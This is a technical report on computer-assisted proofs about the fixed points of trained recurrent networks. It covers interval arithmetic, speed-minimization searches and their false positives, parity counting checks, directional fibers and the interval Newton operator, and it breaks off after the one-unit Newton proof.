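# Computer-assisted proofs that the fixed points of a trained recurrent network exist and that none was missed

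## Fixed points of a recurrent network and what a proof about them must show

A recurrent neural network applies the same update rule repeatedly. Its state is a list of n numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), one for each unit, and at each step it computes the next state from the current state and the input. Its weights set how strongly each unit affects the others. Training adjusts the weights, and they stay fixed afterward. If the input is also held constant, the rule is a function F from states to states, called the update map, and the network goes through the states x, F(x), F(F(x)) and so on. A fixed point, or equilibrium, is a state x with F(x) = x. A network that reaches a fixed point stays there until the input changes.

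The simplest example is the tanh network, F(x) = tanh(Wx + b), where W is an n-by-n matrix of weights, b is a list of n offsets, and tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) maps each coordinate separately to a value between −1 and 1. A constant input only changes b. For instance, *On the dimension of pullback attractors in recurrent neural networks* (2025) uses a fixed-point equation in which the input, multiplied by its own weight matrix, takes the place of b. A different constant input therefore gives a different F and usually different fixed points, so any statement about "the fixed points of the network" is about one constant input.

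The fixed points of F are the zeros of the residual G(x) = x − F(x). The squared length of G(x), called the speed and written q, measures how far the state moves in one step. Numerical searches minimize q to find fixed points. A state where q is small but not zero is called a slow point.

Analysts look for fixed points because they often explain what a trained network does. Fixed points can represent, among other things, stored memories, solutions to optimization problems and waypoints along other attractors, according to *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* (Katz and Reggia, 2016). In a two-bit flip-flop task, for example, a network must remember whether the latest pulse on each of two channels was up or down, so there are four possible memories. The network trained on this task for *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) had four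 attracting fixed points. In networks that classify the sentiment of a text, the states typically move along a line of stable fixed points as the networks process the text, according to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026).

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, reports that networks trained on the same task can share the same arrangement of fixed points even when their weights are very different. This comparison depends on how complete the lists of fixed points are, since missing a fixed point in one network can create a false difference or hide a real one.

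"Fixed point" has a looser meaning in this literature than in mathematics. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) deliberately collects every state slow enough for a good linear approximation, whether or not a true fixed point is there. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) also counts slow points as fixed points. This looser meaning may be adequate for describing how a network behaves over a few dozen steps, but a proof needs the strict definition.

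### Stability and attractors

The behavior of the network near a fixed point x* depends on the Jacobian J of F at x*, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th coordinate of F changes with xⱼ. For a small displacement δ, F(x* + δ) is approximately x* + Jδ, so each step multiplies the displacement by J. If every eigenvalue of J has magnitude below 1 (that is, the spectral radius is below 1), the fixed point attracts all nearby states. If some eigenvalue has magnitude above 1, some nearby states move away. If the largest magnitude is exactly 1, the linear approximation does not determine whether the fixed point attracts nearby states. For a tanh network, J at a fixed point is W with each row i multiplied by 1 − xᵢ².

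Many models from neuroscience run in continuous time, for example as dx/dt = −x + F(x). The right-hand side is −G(x), so the fixed points are the same states, but stability now requires every eigenvalue of J to have real part below 1. An eigenvalue of −1.5 makes a fixed point unstable in discrete time, because the displacement flips sign and grows at each step, but it does not cause instability in continuous time.

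An attractor is a set of states that draws in all nearby states. It may be a single fixed point, a cycle that the network repeats, or a chaotic set. A list of fixed points leaves out the cycles and chaotic sets, and it includes fixed points that are not attractors.

*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (October 2026) applies these ideas to the Continuous Thought Machine, a recent model that classifies an image over a series of internal steps, or "ticks". The model's memory changes at every tick, so each tick has its own update map and its own fixed point. At the fixed points found, the median spectral radius was 0.15 and the largest was 0.95, and the state followed the moving fixed point one tick behind. Untrained versions also had spectral radii below 1, so the attraction comes from the architecture, not from training. This evidence is numerical, and a spectral radius of 0.15 at one state does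 not exclude a second fixed point elsewhere.

The rest of this report also depends on whether a fixed point is nondegenerate. A fixed point is nondegenerate if the Jacobian of G, which is the identity matrix minus J, is invertible, or equivalently if 1 is not an eigenvalue of J. A nondegenerate fixed point need not be stable and can even repel in every direction.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

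Take two units, each driven only by the other:

x₁ = tanh(1.5 x₂), x₂ = tanh(1.5 x₁).

These weights are untrained. They are convenient because the complete list of fixed points takes a few lines to prove and can then be used to check the computer methods.

Suppose that (x₁, x₂) is a fixed point with x₁ > x₂. The hyperbolic tangent is increasing, so tanh(1.5 x₁) > tanh(1.5 x₂). The left side equals x₂ and the right side equals x₁ by the two equations, so x₂ > x₁, a contradiction. The same argument rules out x₁ < x₂. The two coordinates are therefore equal, and their common value x satisfies x = tanh(1.5 x).

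Now let h(x) = tanh(1.5x) − x. It is zero at x = 0 and has slope 0.5 there, so it is positive just to the right of 0. At x = 1 it is negative, because tanh never reaches 1, so h crosses zero at some point a between 0 and 1. The slope of h decreases for positive x, so h rises and then falls, and a is its only positive zero. Since h(−x) = −h(x), its only negative zero is −a. The network therefore has exactly three fixed points, 0 and ±(a, a). Since h(0.858) ≈ 0.0003 and h(0.859) ≈ −0.0003, a lies between 0.858 and 0.859, and a more precise calculation gives a ≈ 0.85856.

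Any factor above 1 would give the same number of solutions as 1.5. A lemma in *Robust Weight Initialization for Tanh Neural Networks with Fixed Point Analysis* (2024) shows that the scalar equation tanh(cx) = x has only the solution 0 when 0 < c ≤ 1, and has three solutions when c > 1, namely 0, one positive and one negative.

At the origin the Jacobian has eigenvalues 1.5 and −1.5, so in discrete time the origin repels in both directions. In continuous time it is a saddle, attracting along one direction and repelling along the other. At ±(a, a) the factor 1 − a² is about 0.263, so the eigenvalues are about ±0.394 and both points attract. The Jacobian does not have 1 as an eigenvalue at any of the three points, so all three are nondegenerate.

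### Two ways to rewrite the equations

Papers on recurrent networks use two forms of the fixed-point equation, and results proved for one carry over to the other. Start from x = tanh(Wx + b) and call the quantity inside the tanh u, so that u = Wx + b and x = tanh(u). Substituting the second equation into the first gives

u = W tanh(u) + b.

Conversely, any solution u of this equation gives a solution x = tanh(u) of the original one. The two sets of fixed points match one to one, even when W is not invertible. The Jacobians at matching fixed points are DW and WD, with the same diagonal matrix D, so they have the same eigenvalues. The change of variables therefore preserves stability and nondegeneracy.

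In neuroscience, the two forms correspond to two kinds of rate model. *Finite-Size Effects on Traveling Wave Solutions to Neural Field Equations* derives both from one system, which reduces to an equation for voltages when the activity responds very fast and to an equation for activities when the voltage responds very fast. Miller and Fumarola (2011), in *Mathematical Equivalence of Two Common Forms of Firing-Rate Models of Neural Networks*, showed that the models are equivalent as a whole, including states that change over time.

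The second rewriting can shrink the problem a great deal. Suppose that W has rank R, which means that it factors as W = PQᵀ, where P and Q have n rows and only R columns. Put z = Qᵀ tanh(u), a list of R numbers. The equation for u becomes u = Pz + b, and inserting this into the definition of z leaves

z = Qᵀ tanh(Pz + b).

These are R equations in R unknowns, however many units the network has. Their solutions z correspond one-to-one with the fixed points u = Pz + b. The fixed points of a 500-unit network with a rank-2 weight matrix lie in a plane.

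*Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) likewise states that R collective variables describe the full dynamics of a rank-R network that receives no outside input. For continuous-time networks with piecewise-linear units, *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) shows that the part of the state outside the R-dimensional subspace decays to zero whatever happens inside it, so the remaining directions cannot contribute.

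The reduction is exact only when the matrix has rank exactly R. Ordinary training does not produce such a matrix, but *Latent computing by biological neural networks* notes that a low-rank matrix often approximates the trained one. A proof about the approximation does not apply to the trained network unless it also bounds the effect of what the approximation dropped.

### Four different claims

A numerical search ends with a list of states at which the speed is very small. Readers are tempted to conclude several things from such a list, and these need different proofs:

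- A fixed point exists in a stated region. In the two-unit network, the square with both coordinates between 0.85 and 0.87 contains one.
- It is the only fixed point in that region. This too is true of the small square, and it leaves the rest of the plane open.
- The list for a region is complete. For the square [−1, 1]² the complete list is 0 and ±(a, a).
- The list of attractors is complete. The two attracting fixed points do not make such a list here, because the network can also alternate forever between (a, −a) and (−a, a), and this cycle attracts nearby states.

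A small residual does not prove that a true solution is anywhere near, which Rump (2010), in a long review of methods for rigorous computation, lists among the well-known pitfalls. A proof can come from a theorem whose assumptions a computer can check, and Rump makes this the design principle for the whole subject. The checked inequalities are the certificate. If the check succeeds, the theorem's conclusion holds. If it fails, usually nothing follows, so a failed test for existence is no evidence that the fixed point is absent.

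Proving that each listed fixed point exists does not prove that the list is complete. The proof must also show that G has no other zeros. In a tanh network, every coordinate of a fixed point is a value of tanh, so all fixed points lie inside the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ and the proof only has to cover that cube. For units without an upper limit, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(0, x), bounding the fixed points requires a separate argument.

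Rump observes that verification methods solve well-posed problems, meaning those whose solution is at least locally unique and varies continuously with the data. A true line of fixed points fails this condition. Every point on the line maps to itself, so J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 there, and an arbitrarily small change to the weights can break the line into separate points or leave only slow points. The line in the sentiment networks is therefore awkward to certify, however useful it is as a description.

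Some special networks have exact continuous families of fixed points. For example, a single ReLU unit that feeds its own state back with weight 1 and no offset leaves every nonnegative number fixed. In *Fixed points of nonnegative neural networks*, Piotrowski, Cavalcante and Gabor (2021) proved that, under mild conditions, the fixed points of a network with nonnegative weights and offsets form an interval along a ray, possibly a single point.

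### What Brouwer's theorem gives at once

Proving that a tanh network has a fixed point requires no computation. By Brouwer's theorem, as stated in the textbook *Economic Networks* (2022), a continuous function that maps a convex, closed and bounded set into itself has at least one fixed point in that set. The cube [−1, 1]ⁿ is such a set, and the update map of a tanh network sends every state into it, so the network has at least one fixed point for any weights and any constant input.

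In one dimension, a fixed point exists because the residual x − F(x) cannot be positive at −1 or negative at 1, so it must be zero somewhere in [−1, 1].

The same argument also works for networks that don't use tanh. *Learning Topology and Dynamics of Large Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014) applies it to continuous-time networks with bounded activation functions. In *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, Pethick (2026) applies it to recurrent-depth models, which repeatedly apply one shared block of layers to an internal state. A normalization layer inside the block keeps the state bounded, which guarantees a fixed point. Without a bound, a fixed point may not exist. For example, a ReLU unit with the rule x → max(0, x + 1) has none, because every step increases x. For networks with nonnegative weights and offsets, Piotrowski and his coauthors replace boundedness with another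 condition. If all layers use ReLU, a fixed point exists whenever the product of the weight matrices has spectral radius below 1.

Proving only that a fixed point exists somewhere in the cube is a weak result. Brouwer's theorem does not give the location, number or stability of the fixed points. In the two-unit network, the guaranteed point could be any of the three, and the theorem adds nothing because the origin is obviously fixed when b = 0. Uniqueness requires a different argument. The 2014 paper on large networks establishes it by proving, under further conditions, that every trajectory converges exponentially to one equilibrium. No argument of that kind can work for a network with three equilibria.

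### Arithmetic with intervals

Brouwer's theorem is useful here only when applied to a small region around a reported point, which requires bounding F over the entire region. A computer can do this with interval arithmetic, but not by evaluating F at many sample states.

An interval [a, b] contains every number from a to b. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and the difference [a, b] − [c, d] is [a − d, b − c]. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. An increasing function f, such as tanh, maps [a, b] to [f(a), f(b)]. A box is a product of intervals, one for each coordinate of the state.

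A computer stores only finitely many digits, so interval arithmetic rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. In *Interval Analysis*, Goldsztejn (2013) gives the example of 1 divided by 3, which becomes [0.33333333333333, 0.33333333333334]. With this outward rounding, the computed interval always contains the true value. Because this holds for every operation, it also holds for a whole formula. Functions such as tanh need special care. Rump points out that ordinary function libraries, though probably accurate, are unsuitable as they stand because nobody has proved their accuracy. Rigorous software therefore includes its own versions of these functions.

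Floating-point results can agree across precisions and still be wrong. Rump constructed an expression in two variables that came out as 1.1726… in single, double and extended precision, although its true value is −0.8274…. Goldsztejn evaluated Rump's function with intervals and obtained a range from about −3.9 × 10²² to 3.7 × 10²², which is too wide to be a useful estimate but does contain the true value.

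Bounding the residual over a box can rule out fixed points at all of the box's infinitely many states with a single calculation. In the two-unit network, if x₁ lies in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [−1, 0], then tanh(1.5 x₂) lies in [−0.9052, 0], and the first coordinate of the residual, x₁ − tanh(1.5 x₂), lies in [0.5, 1.9052]. This coordinate is never zero, so the box contains no fixed point.

The weakness of the method is overestimation. If X is the interval [3.14, 3.15], then X − X evaluates to [−0.01, 0.01] instead of 0, because the subtraction rule treats the two occurrences of X as independent. The result is twice as wide as X. Goldsztejn's example xy + 3x, with x in [1, 2] and y in [−1, 1], evaluates to [1, 8]. Rewritten as x(y + 3), where each variable occurs once, it gives the exact range, [2, 8]. Rump states as a general theorem that if every variable occurs at most once, the interval result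 is exact apart from rounding.

The scalar equation of the two-unit network illustrates this overestimation. On [0.2, 0.5] the function x − tanh(1.5 x) stays between about −0.139 and −0.091, so it has no zero there. Its interval evaluation is [−0.4352, 0.2087], which contains 0 and so cannot rule out a zero. On the shorter interval [0.3, 0.35] the evaluation is [−0.1816, −0.0718], which excludes 0. Cutting a region into smaller pieces reduces the overestimation, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of coordinates.

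Overestimation also offsets part of the gain from the low-rank form, which has fewer dimensions to search but looser bounds in each. In x = tanh(Wx + b), the i-th residual contains each coordinate once, except that xᵢ occurs twice if the unit feeds back on itself. In z = Qᵀ tanh(Pz + b), each of the R unknowns can occur in all n tanh terms of a single residual.

Repeating operations widens the intervals further. Rump took Newton's iteration for the square root of 2, replaced every operation with its interval version and started from [1.4, 1.5]. After five steps the interval had grown to about [−12.2, 8.5]. Rigorous methods have to rearrange the calculation to avoid this growth, and much of their design is about how to do that.

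Let B be the square with both coordinates in [0.85, 0.87]. Interval evaluation of the update map F gives [0.8551, 0.8631] for each coordinate, which lies inside [0.85, 0.87]. F therefore maps B into itself, and by Brouwer's theorem B contains a fixed point. Over the same square the nonzero entries of the Jacobian are at most 0.404, so F brings any two distinct states of B closer together, measured by their larger coordinate difference. F leaves fixed points where they are, so B cannot contain two of them. With this choice of box, proving existence and uniqueness near (a, a) takes only four rounded values of tanh and a comparison.

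The same test fails at the origin, even though the origin is a nondegenerate fixed point. F stretches every small square centered there, so it never maps one into itself. Applying the test to F directly works only where F contracts, and a trained network may have many unstable fixed points that matter to its computation. The Krawczyk operator avoids this problem by replacing F with a Newton-like map that has the same fixed point and contracts near it.

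## Searching for fixed points by minimizing speed

A certificate covers one small region, so an analyst must first find roughly where the fixed points are. Running the network forward leads to the attracting ones, and running a continuous-time network backward leads to those that repel in every direction, but neither leads to a saddle. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced the now-standard search method, which uses an ordinary optimizer to minimize the speed q. The speed is zero at every fixed point, whatever its stability, and positive everywhere else.

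### The procedure

To choose starting states, the analyst runs the trained network on its task, records the states it passes through and draws a random subset of them. The search needs more than one starting state because q usually has many local minima.

An optimizer adjusts each starting state, with the weights fixed, until q stops falling. Sussillo and Barak gave a general-purpose Matlab routine the gradient of q and the Gauss-Newton matrix, which approximates the second derivatives. Wherever J − I is invertible, a full Gauss-Newton step is the same as a Newton step on F(x) = x. Early programs relied on derivatives written by hand for one type of network, so they were hard to use on more complicated ones. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) uses automatic differentiation instead, so it works for any architecture, including gated ones such as the long short-term memory network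 (LSTM).

The analyst then discards every result whose q is above some threshold. Sussillo and Barak set the optimizer's tolerance to 10⁻³⁰ for two of their tasks. They counted a result as a fixed point if its q was about as small as the tolerance, and as a "ghost" if it was a local minimum with a larger q.

Many starts end at the same point, apart from small numerical differences, so the next step merges duplicates. The defaults of rnntoolkit, a Python package, illustrate typical values: a tolerance of 10⁻¹² on q, a tolerance of 10⁻³ for distinguishing points, at most 5,000 iterations, and single-precision arithmetic. Two distinct fixed points closer together than the merging tolerance count as one. By default, rnntoolkit also drops "outliers" that lie far from the rest, and BrainPy, another package, can do the same. Dropping outliers makes sense for describing the states the network uses,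 but it can discard true fixed points.

Finally, the analyst computes the Jacobian at each remaining point and reads the stability off its eigenvalues.

### What searches have returned

Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a 1,000-unit network trained to store three bits, a larger version of the two-bit flip-flop task. The network started with random weights, and training changed only the weights of the output, which feeds back into the network. From 600 starting states, the search returned 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attracting, one for each of the 2³ possible memories. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. To test whether the network uses a saddle when it switches memories, they raised the strength of an input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. With each increase, the trajectory passed closer to the saddle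 between the two memories, until the pulse was strong enough to switch the network to the new memory. Golub and Sussillo repeated the task with a 16-unit LSTM and again found eight stable fixed points and a number of saddles.

Studies of sentiment classifiers use more starting states and looser thresholds. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected about 500 approximate fixed points for each of four architectures, accepting any point with q below 10⁻⁸. They report similar results for other thresholds. The follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, started its searches from 10,000 states.

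At the other extreme, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, used six starting points per search. They trained 100-unit networks to switch their output between four frequency bands and examined two of the bands in one network. For each band, they started from the network's average state during that rhythm and from five copies of it with random perturbations of standard deviation 0.01. They accepted results with q below 10⁻¹⁰, and the points they found had q below 10⁻¹⁸. For each band, all six starts led to the same point, which they took as a sign that it is "locally isolated". This is evidence only about a very small neighborhood in a 100-dimensional space, but that is enough for their main use of the two points, which relies on each having an unstable oscillation at a frequency inside its own band (27.7 Hz and 34.4 Hz).

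These thresholds are hard to compare because the papers define q differently. Sussillo and Barak use half the squared length of the residual, Yamaguti and Nakamura use the whole squared length, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues divide the squared length by the number of units. With the last definition, a threshold of 10⁻⁸ in a 200-unit network allows a squared length of 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 20,000 times the limit in the rhythm study. The time step also affects q. In the rhythm networks, each unit moves only a fraction (initially 0.02) of the way toward its new value at each step. This makes every residual small, whether or not a fixed point is near. At a fraction of 0.02, q is 2,500 times smaller than if the units moved the whole way.

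### Where the gradient vanishes

The optimizer stops where the gradient of q is zero or nearly zero. To see which states these are, write r(x) = F(x) − x, so that q = r₁² + … + rₙ². Differentiating with respect to xᵢ gives

∂q/∂xᵢ = 2 Σₖ rₖ ∂rₖ/∂xᵢ.

The derivative ∂rₖ/∂xᵢ is the entry of J in row k and column i, minus 1 if k = i. In matrix form,

∇q = 2 (J − I)ᵀ (F(x) − x).

If J − I is invertible, so is its transpose, and the gradient is zero only where F(x) = x. A false minimum can therefore occur only where J has 1 as an eigenvalue, which is also the condition that makes a fixed point degenerate. At such a state, (J − I)ᵀ can send a nonzero F(x) − x to zero, and the optimizer then stops even though x is not a fixed point.

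Sussillo and Barak list the possibilities for continuous-time networks, where the Jacobian of the rate of change takes the place of J − I. Either the rate of change is zero, or the whole Jacobian is zero, or the rate of change is an eigenvector of the Jacobian with eigenvalue 0. They expect most local minima in large networks to be of the last kind, since it asks much less of the matrix than being zero altogether. (By their own gradient formula the eigenvector belongs to the transposed Jacobian. The distinction disappears for symmetric matrices.)

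They give an example with two variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + 1/4 + a), dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂.

Fixed points satisfy x₁ = x₂ and (x₁ − 1/2)² = −a, so there are two when a is negative and none when a is positive. For small positive a, q still has a local minimum at (1/2, 1/2 + a/2), where both rates of change equal −a/2. The Jacobian there has eigenvalues 0 and −2. Nearby trajectories move quickly toward a common path, then slowly along it, past where the two fixed points were when a was negative.

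In practice an optimizer stops before the gradient is exactly zero, so a nearly singular J − I can also leave a large residual, F(x) − x, where the gradient is tiny. If s is the smallest singular value of J − I, the gradient is at least 2s times as long as the residual. The residual is therefore at most as long as the gradient when s is 0.5, but can be up to 500,000 times as long when s is 10⁻⁶.

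### A false positive

Take a single unit with the update map

F(x) = tanh(1.5x) − 0.13837.

This is the scalar map from the two-unit network with a small number subtracted. Using x + 0.13837 as the state instead of x turns it into an ordinary tanh unit with an offset inside the tanh.

The displacement F(x) − x is tanh(1.5x) − x − 0.13837. Its slope, 1.5(1 − tanh²(1.5x)) − 1, is zero where tanh(1.5x) = ±1/√3, which gives x ≈ ±0.43899. For positive x, the displacement is largest at x ≈ 0.43899, where tanh(1.5x) − x is about 0.1383643 and the displacement is about −5.7 × 10⁻⁶. The displacement is therefore negative for every positive x, so the unit has no positive fixed point. Its only fixed point is near −1.058.

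Squaring the displacement gives q, which has a local minimum of about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ at x ≈ 0.439. This is below the threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, as is q at every state between about 0.437 and 0.441. Running the search from more starting states does not help. Gradient descent ends at the false point from any start above −0.439 and at the true one from any start below −0.439, so an analyst who uses only positive starting states will see every run converge to the same false point.

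A stricter threshold would reject this example, but a similar one would still pass. With an offset of 0.1383644 instead of 0.13837, the map still has no fixed point, but the minimum of q drops to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵, and choosing the offset more finely makes it as small as desired. With an offset of 0.13836, the map has two fixed points about 0.0045 apart. The size of q alone cannot distinguish these cases. Bounding the residual over whole boxes can distinguish them, as the section on branch and bound shows for this map. SCYFI, an algorithm for piecewise-linear networks, solves exact linear equations instead of minimizing q.

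How often false minima occur in practice depends on the network. In the example, a false minimum falls below 10⁻¹⁰ only if the offset lies in a window 10⁻⁵ wide, which would rarely happen if the offset were random. A false minimum at 10⁻¹⁸, the value Yamaguti and Nakamura reached, would require an offset within 10⁻⁹ of the critical value. But training on a memory task does not produce random weights. A network that stores a continuous quantity must have, at many states, an eigenvalue close to 1 along the direction in which it stores that quantity. Analysts most often report long lists of fixed points in these networks, where a small q is the weakest evidence that a fixed point exists.

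### When a slow point is enough

Many analysts would reply that approximate fixed points also serve their purpose. They want to replace the network near a state with a linear system, as *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* does, and this only requires the displacement F(x) − x to be small compared with the linear term.

Sussillo and Barak give two inequalities for when the linear description works. In the notation used here, for a deviation δ from the chosen state, (J − I)δ must be longer than both F(x) − x and the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion. At a true fixed point, the first inequality holds for all small δ that J − I does not send to zero. At a slow point, the first fails very close to the state and the second fails far away, but there can still be a ring of deviations in between where both hold.

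Sussillo and Barak also argue that slow points can be what a task requires, because few tasks need infinite memory and noise makes a very slow point indistinguishable from a fixed one. They tested a 100-unit network trained to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires it to hold two numbers. The trained network had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, where a designer might have built a plane of fixed points. To see the drift, they ran the network from states on the sheet for 1,000 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds for a normal trial. Then they replaced the network with a sequence of linear systems, each taken from the nearest of 2,000 slow points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰. The cutoff was a compromise, since a smaller one makes each linear system more accurate and a larger one covers more of the sheet. After a new pulse, the linear systems had to store its value,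 which they did with a mean squared error of 0.0067, and shift the previous value into second place, with an error of 0.074.

The sentiment networks can be defended in the same way. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the slowest mode near their approximate fixed points decays over roughly 1,000 words, while the average review in their Yelp data has about 175, so any eventual drift of the state makes no difference to the classification. The false positive above behaves similarly. A state that starts at 0.439 moves by only about 0.001 in 175 steps, and one that starts at 0.6 needs about 1,400 steps to get below 0.3.

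Slow points can support claims about what a network does over the length of its task, if someone checks the drift and the linear approximation over that length. They do not support claims about how many fixed points the network has or where it ends up, which for the unit in the example is −1.058. On a line or sheet of slow points, the number found depends on how many starting points the analyst used and where they set the threshold, so the 500 points per architecture are samples along a curve.

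### Counting as a check

For networks with bounded units, such as tanh networks, counting the fixed points in a list can show that the list is wrong. In one dimension, x − F(x) is negative far to the left and positive far to the right. It crosses zero at each nondegenerate fixed point, so if all fixed points are nondegenerate, their number is odd. Topological degree theory gives the same result in any number of dimensions. A search on the single unit above returns two points, −1.058 and 0.439, so this list must be wrong if all the unit's fixed points are nondegenerate.

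The 26 fixed points of the flip-flop network fail this test, and the argument in this case does not require nondegeneracy. Sussillo and Barak give equations without offsets for the network and set the inputs to zero for the search. The origin is then a fixed point, and because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the others come in pairs x and −x, so a complete finite list has an odd number of entries. The list of 26 therefore misses at least one fixed point or contains a state that is not fixed. With a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰, a missed fixed point is much more likely.

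A finer version of the count suggests that the flip-flop network's list is missing more than one fixed point. In continuous-time networks of this kind, each nondegenerate fixed point counts as +1 if it has an even number of unstable directions and −1 if it has an odd number. The values over the complete list add up to 1. In the two-unit network, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For the fixed points found in the flip-flop network, it is 8 + 2 − 16 = −6, so at least seven are missing if all the network's fixed points are nondegenerate.

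The same paper reports two fixed points for the moving-average network, with q around 10⁻²¹, and Sussillo and Barak concede that both might be ghosts. They also trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each set by its own constant input, and found one fixed point for 47 of the inputs and "exactly two" for the other four. An even count again means that there is another fixed point or that one of the two is degenerate or false, but an odd count doesn't prove that the points are real or that none was missed. This doesn't affect their explanations of how the networks work, which rest on the points they did find.

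Adding more starting points does not reliably prevent missed fixed points. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (2022) describes earlier theoretical work which found that, in large networks with random weights, the number of fixed points just above the threshold for chaos grows exponentially with the number of units. Training may reduce that number, but an analyst cannot assume that it does. Starting only from states that the network visits is sensible, but it leaves the rest of the space unsearched.

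### Directional fibers

Katz and Reggia tried to make the search less dependent on starting states. Choose a nonzero vector c and consider all states whose displacement F(x) − x is parallel to c, meaning that

F(x) − x = αc

for some number α, which may be negative or zero. These are n equations in the n + 1 unknowns x₁, …, xₙ and α, so the solutions normally form curves, and their union is the directional fiber of c. At a fixed point the displacement is zero, which is αc with α = 0. Every fixed point therefore lies on the fiber, whichever c one chooses, and an analyst can find fixed points by walking along it and noting where α is zero.

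For the two-unit network and c = (1, 1), the displacements of both coordinates have to be equal:

tanh(1.5x₂) − x₁ = tanh(1.5x₁) − x₂.

Rearranging gives x₂ + tanh(1.5x₂) = x₁ + tanh(1.5x₁). The function x + tanh(1.5x) is increasing, so x₁ = x₂, and the fiber is the diagonal line. Along it, α equals tanh(1.5x) − x, which is zero at −a, 0 and a. A single traversal of the diagonal therefore passes through all three fixed points, including the unstable one at the origin.

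In larger networks, a program follows the curve in short steps. At the current point it computes the tangent, the direction in which x and α can change without violating the n equations to first order. It then uses Newton's method to solve the n equations together with one more, which requires the new point to lie a distance θ ahead along the tangent. A step that is too large could land on a different part of the fiber and skip everything in between. Katz and Reggia proved that, when the weight matrix is invertible and the tangent is unique, a computable step size guarantees that Newton's method converges to the point that continuous movement along the curve would have reached. They derived this step size from how much the slope of tanh can change within the step. The program avoids turning back by choosing each new tangent to point forward relative to the previous one.

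Katz and Reggia also replaced the arbitrary threshold on q with a test based on rounding error. For each state, they bounded the difference between the computed and true values of F(x) − x. They rejected the state if the computed value exceeded this bound in any coordinate, since such a state is not a fixed point. A state that passes may be a fixed point to within machine precision. In double precision, the test rejects the false positive at 0.439 because its displacement of 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ is billions of times larger than the rounding error. The bound is not fully rigorous, because they estimated the error of the tanh function from 2¹⁶ sample values. They counted two points as duplicates only if the points differed by less than 2⁻²¹, about 5 × 10⁻⁷, in every coordinate.

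They compared the method with a local solver that returns both fixed points and slow points. In the ten networks whose results they plot, five with 10 units and five with 64, every point from the fiber passed the rounding test by a wide margin. On one of the 64-unit networks, the fiber found 694 fixed points that the solver missed and missed 476 that the solver found, a lead of 218. Some of the points rejected from the solver's output were borderline, so they checked whether misclassification could explain the lead. There were only 86 borderline points, too few to account for it even if each had been a separate true fixed point. Across the networks of 24 to 64 units where the fiber had a clear lead, the number of borderline points averaged 27.7% of that lead.

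The 476 points matter more for completeness, because the walk did not reach them even though they all lie on the fiber, as every fixed point does. A fiber can consist of several separate curves, and a walk follows only one.

A network of two units that do not affect each other shows how this can happen. Let the first follow x₁ → tanh(1.5x₁) and the second x₂ → tanh(1.5x₂) + 0.05. The first has fixed points at about −0.859, 0 and 0.859, and the second at about −0.769, −0.102 and 0.936, so the pair has nine. With c = (1, 1) the fiber is the set of states where

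tanh(1.5x₁) − x₁ = tanh(1.5x₂) − x₂ + 0.05.

This set has two pieces, an unbounded curve and a closed loop around the state (0.439, −0.439). The loop contains the four fixed points with x₁ equal to 0 or 0.859 and x₂ equal to −0.769 or −0.102. Following the unbounded curve reaches the other five fixed points but never these four, even with exact arithmetic and unlimited steps.

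## Certifying one fixed point with interval Newton and Krawczyk operators

Evaluating F over a small box can prove that a true fixed point lies near a candidate from a search or fiber walk, but this test fails at saddles and repelling points. Newton's method converges to any nondegenerate fixed point, stable or not, from a close enough start, and its interval versions can prove that the point exists.

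### One unit

Take a single unit with residual G(x) = x − F(x). Let X be an interval and m a point in it, usually the midpoint. If X contains a fixed point x*, then G(x*) = 0, and by the mean value theorem there is a point ξ between m and x* with

0 = G(m) + G'(ξ)(x* − m).

If the slope G'(ξ) is not zero, then x* = m − G(m)/G'(ξ). The point ξ is unknown, but it lies in X, so interval arithmetic can bound the slope. Let G'(X) be an interval that contains the slope of G at every point of X, and suppose that it does not contain 0. Then x* lies in

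N(X) = m − G(m)/G'(X).

This formula defines the interval Newton operator. In Goldsztejn's picture, the lines through the point (m, G(m)) with slopes in G'(X) form a cone that encloses the graph of G over X, and N(X) is where the cone meets the horizontal axis.

There are three possible verdicts:

- If N(X) lies inside X, then X contains exactly one fixed point.
- If N(X) and X have no point in common, then X contains no fixed point.
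- In all other cases the test is undecided. Any fixed point in X must lie in the overlap of X and N(X), so a program can repeat the test there.

Any fixed point in X also lies in N(X), so X contains none if the two intervals are disjoint. X contains at most one fixed point because the slope of G is nonzero throughout X. To prove existence when N(X) lies inside X, suppose the slope is positive and let x₂ be the right end of X. By the mean value theorem, G(x₂) = G(m) + G'(ξ₂)(x₂ − m) for some ξ₂ in X. Since N(X) lies inside X, m − G(m)/G'(ξ₂) is at most x₂, and rearranging gives G(x₂) ≥ 0. The same argument gives G ≤ 0 at the left end, so G is zero somewhere in X.

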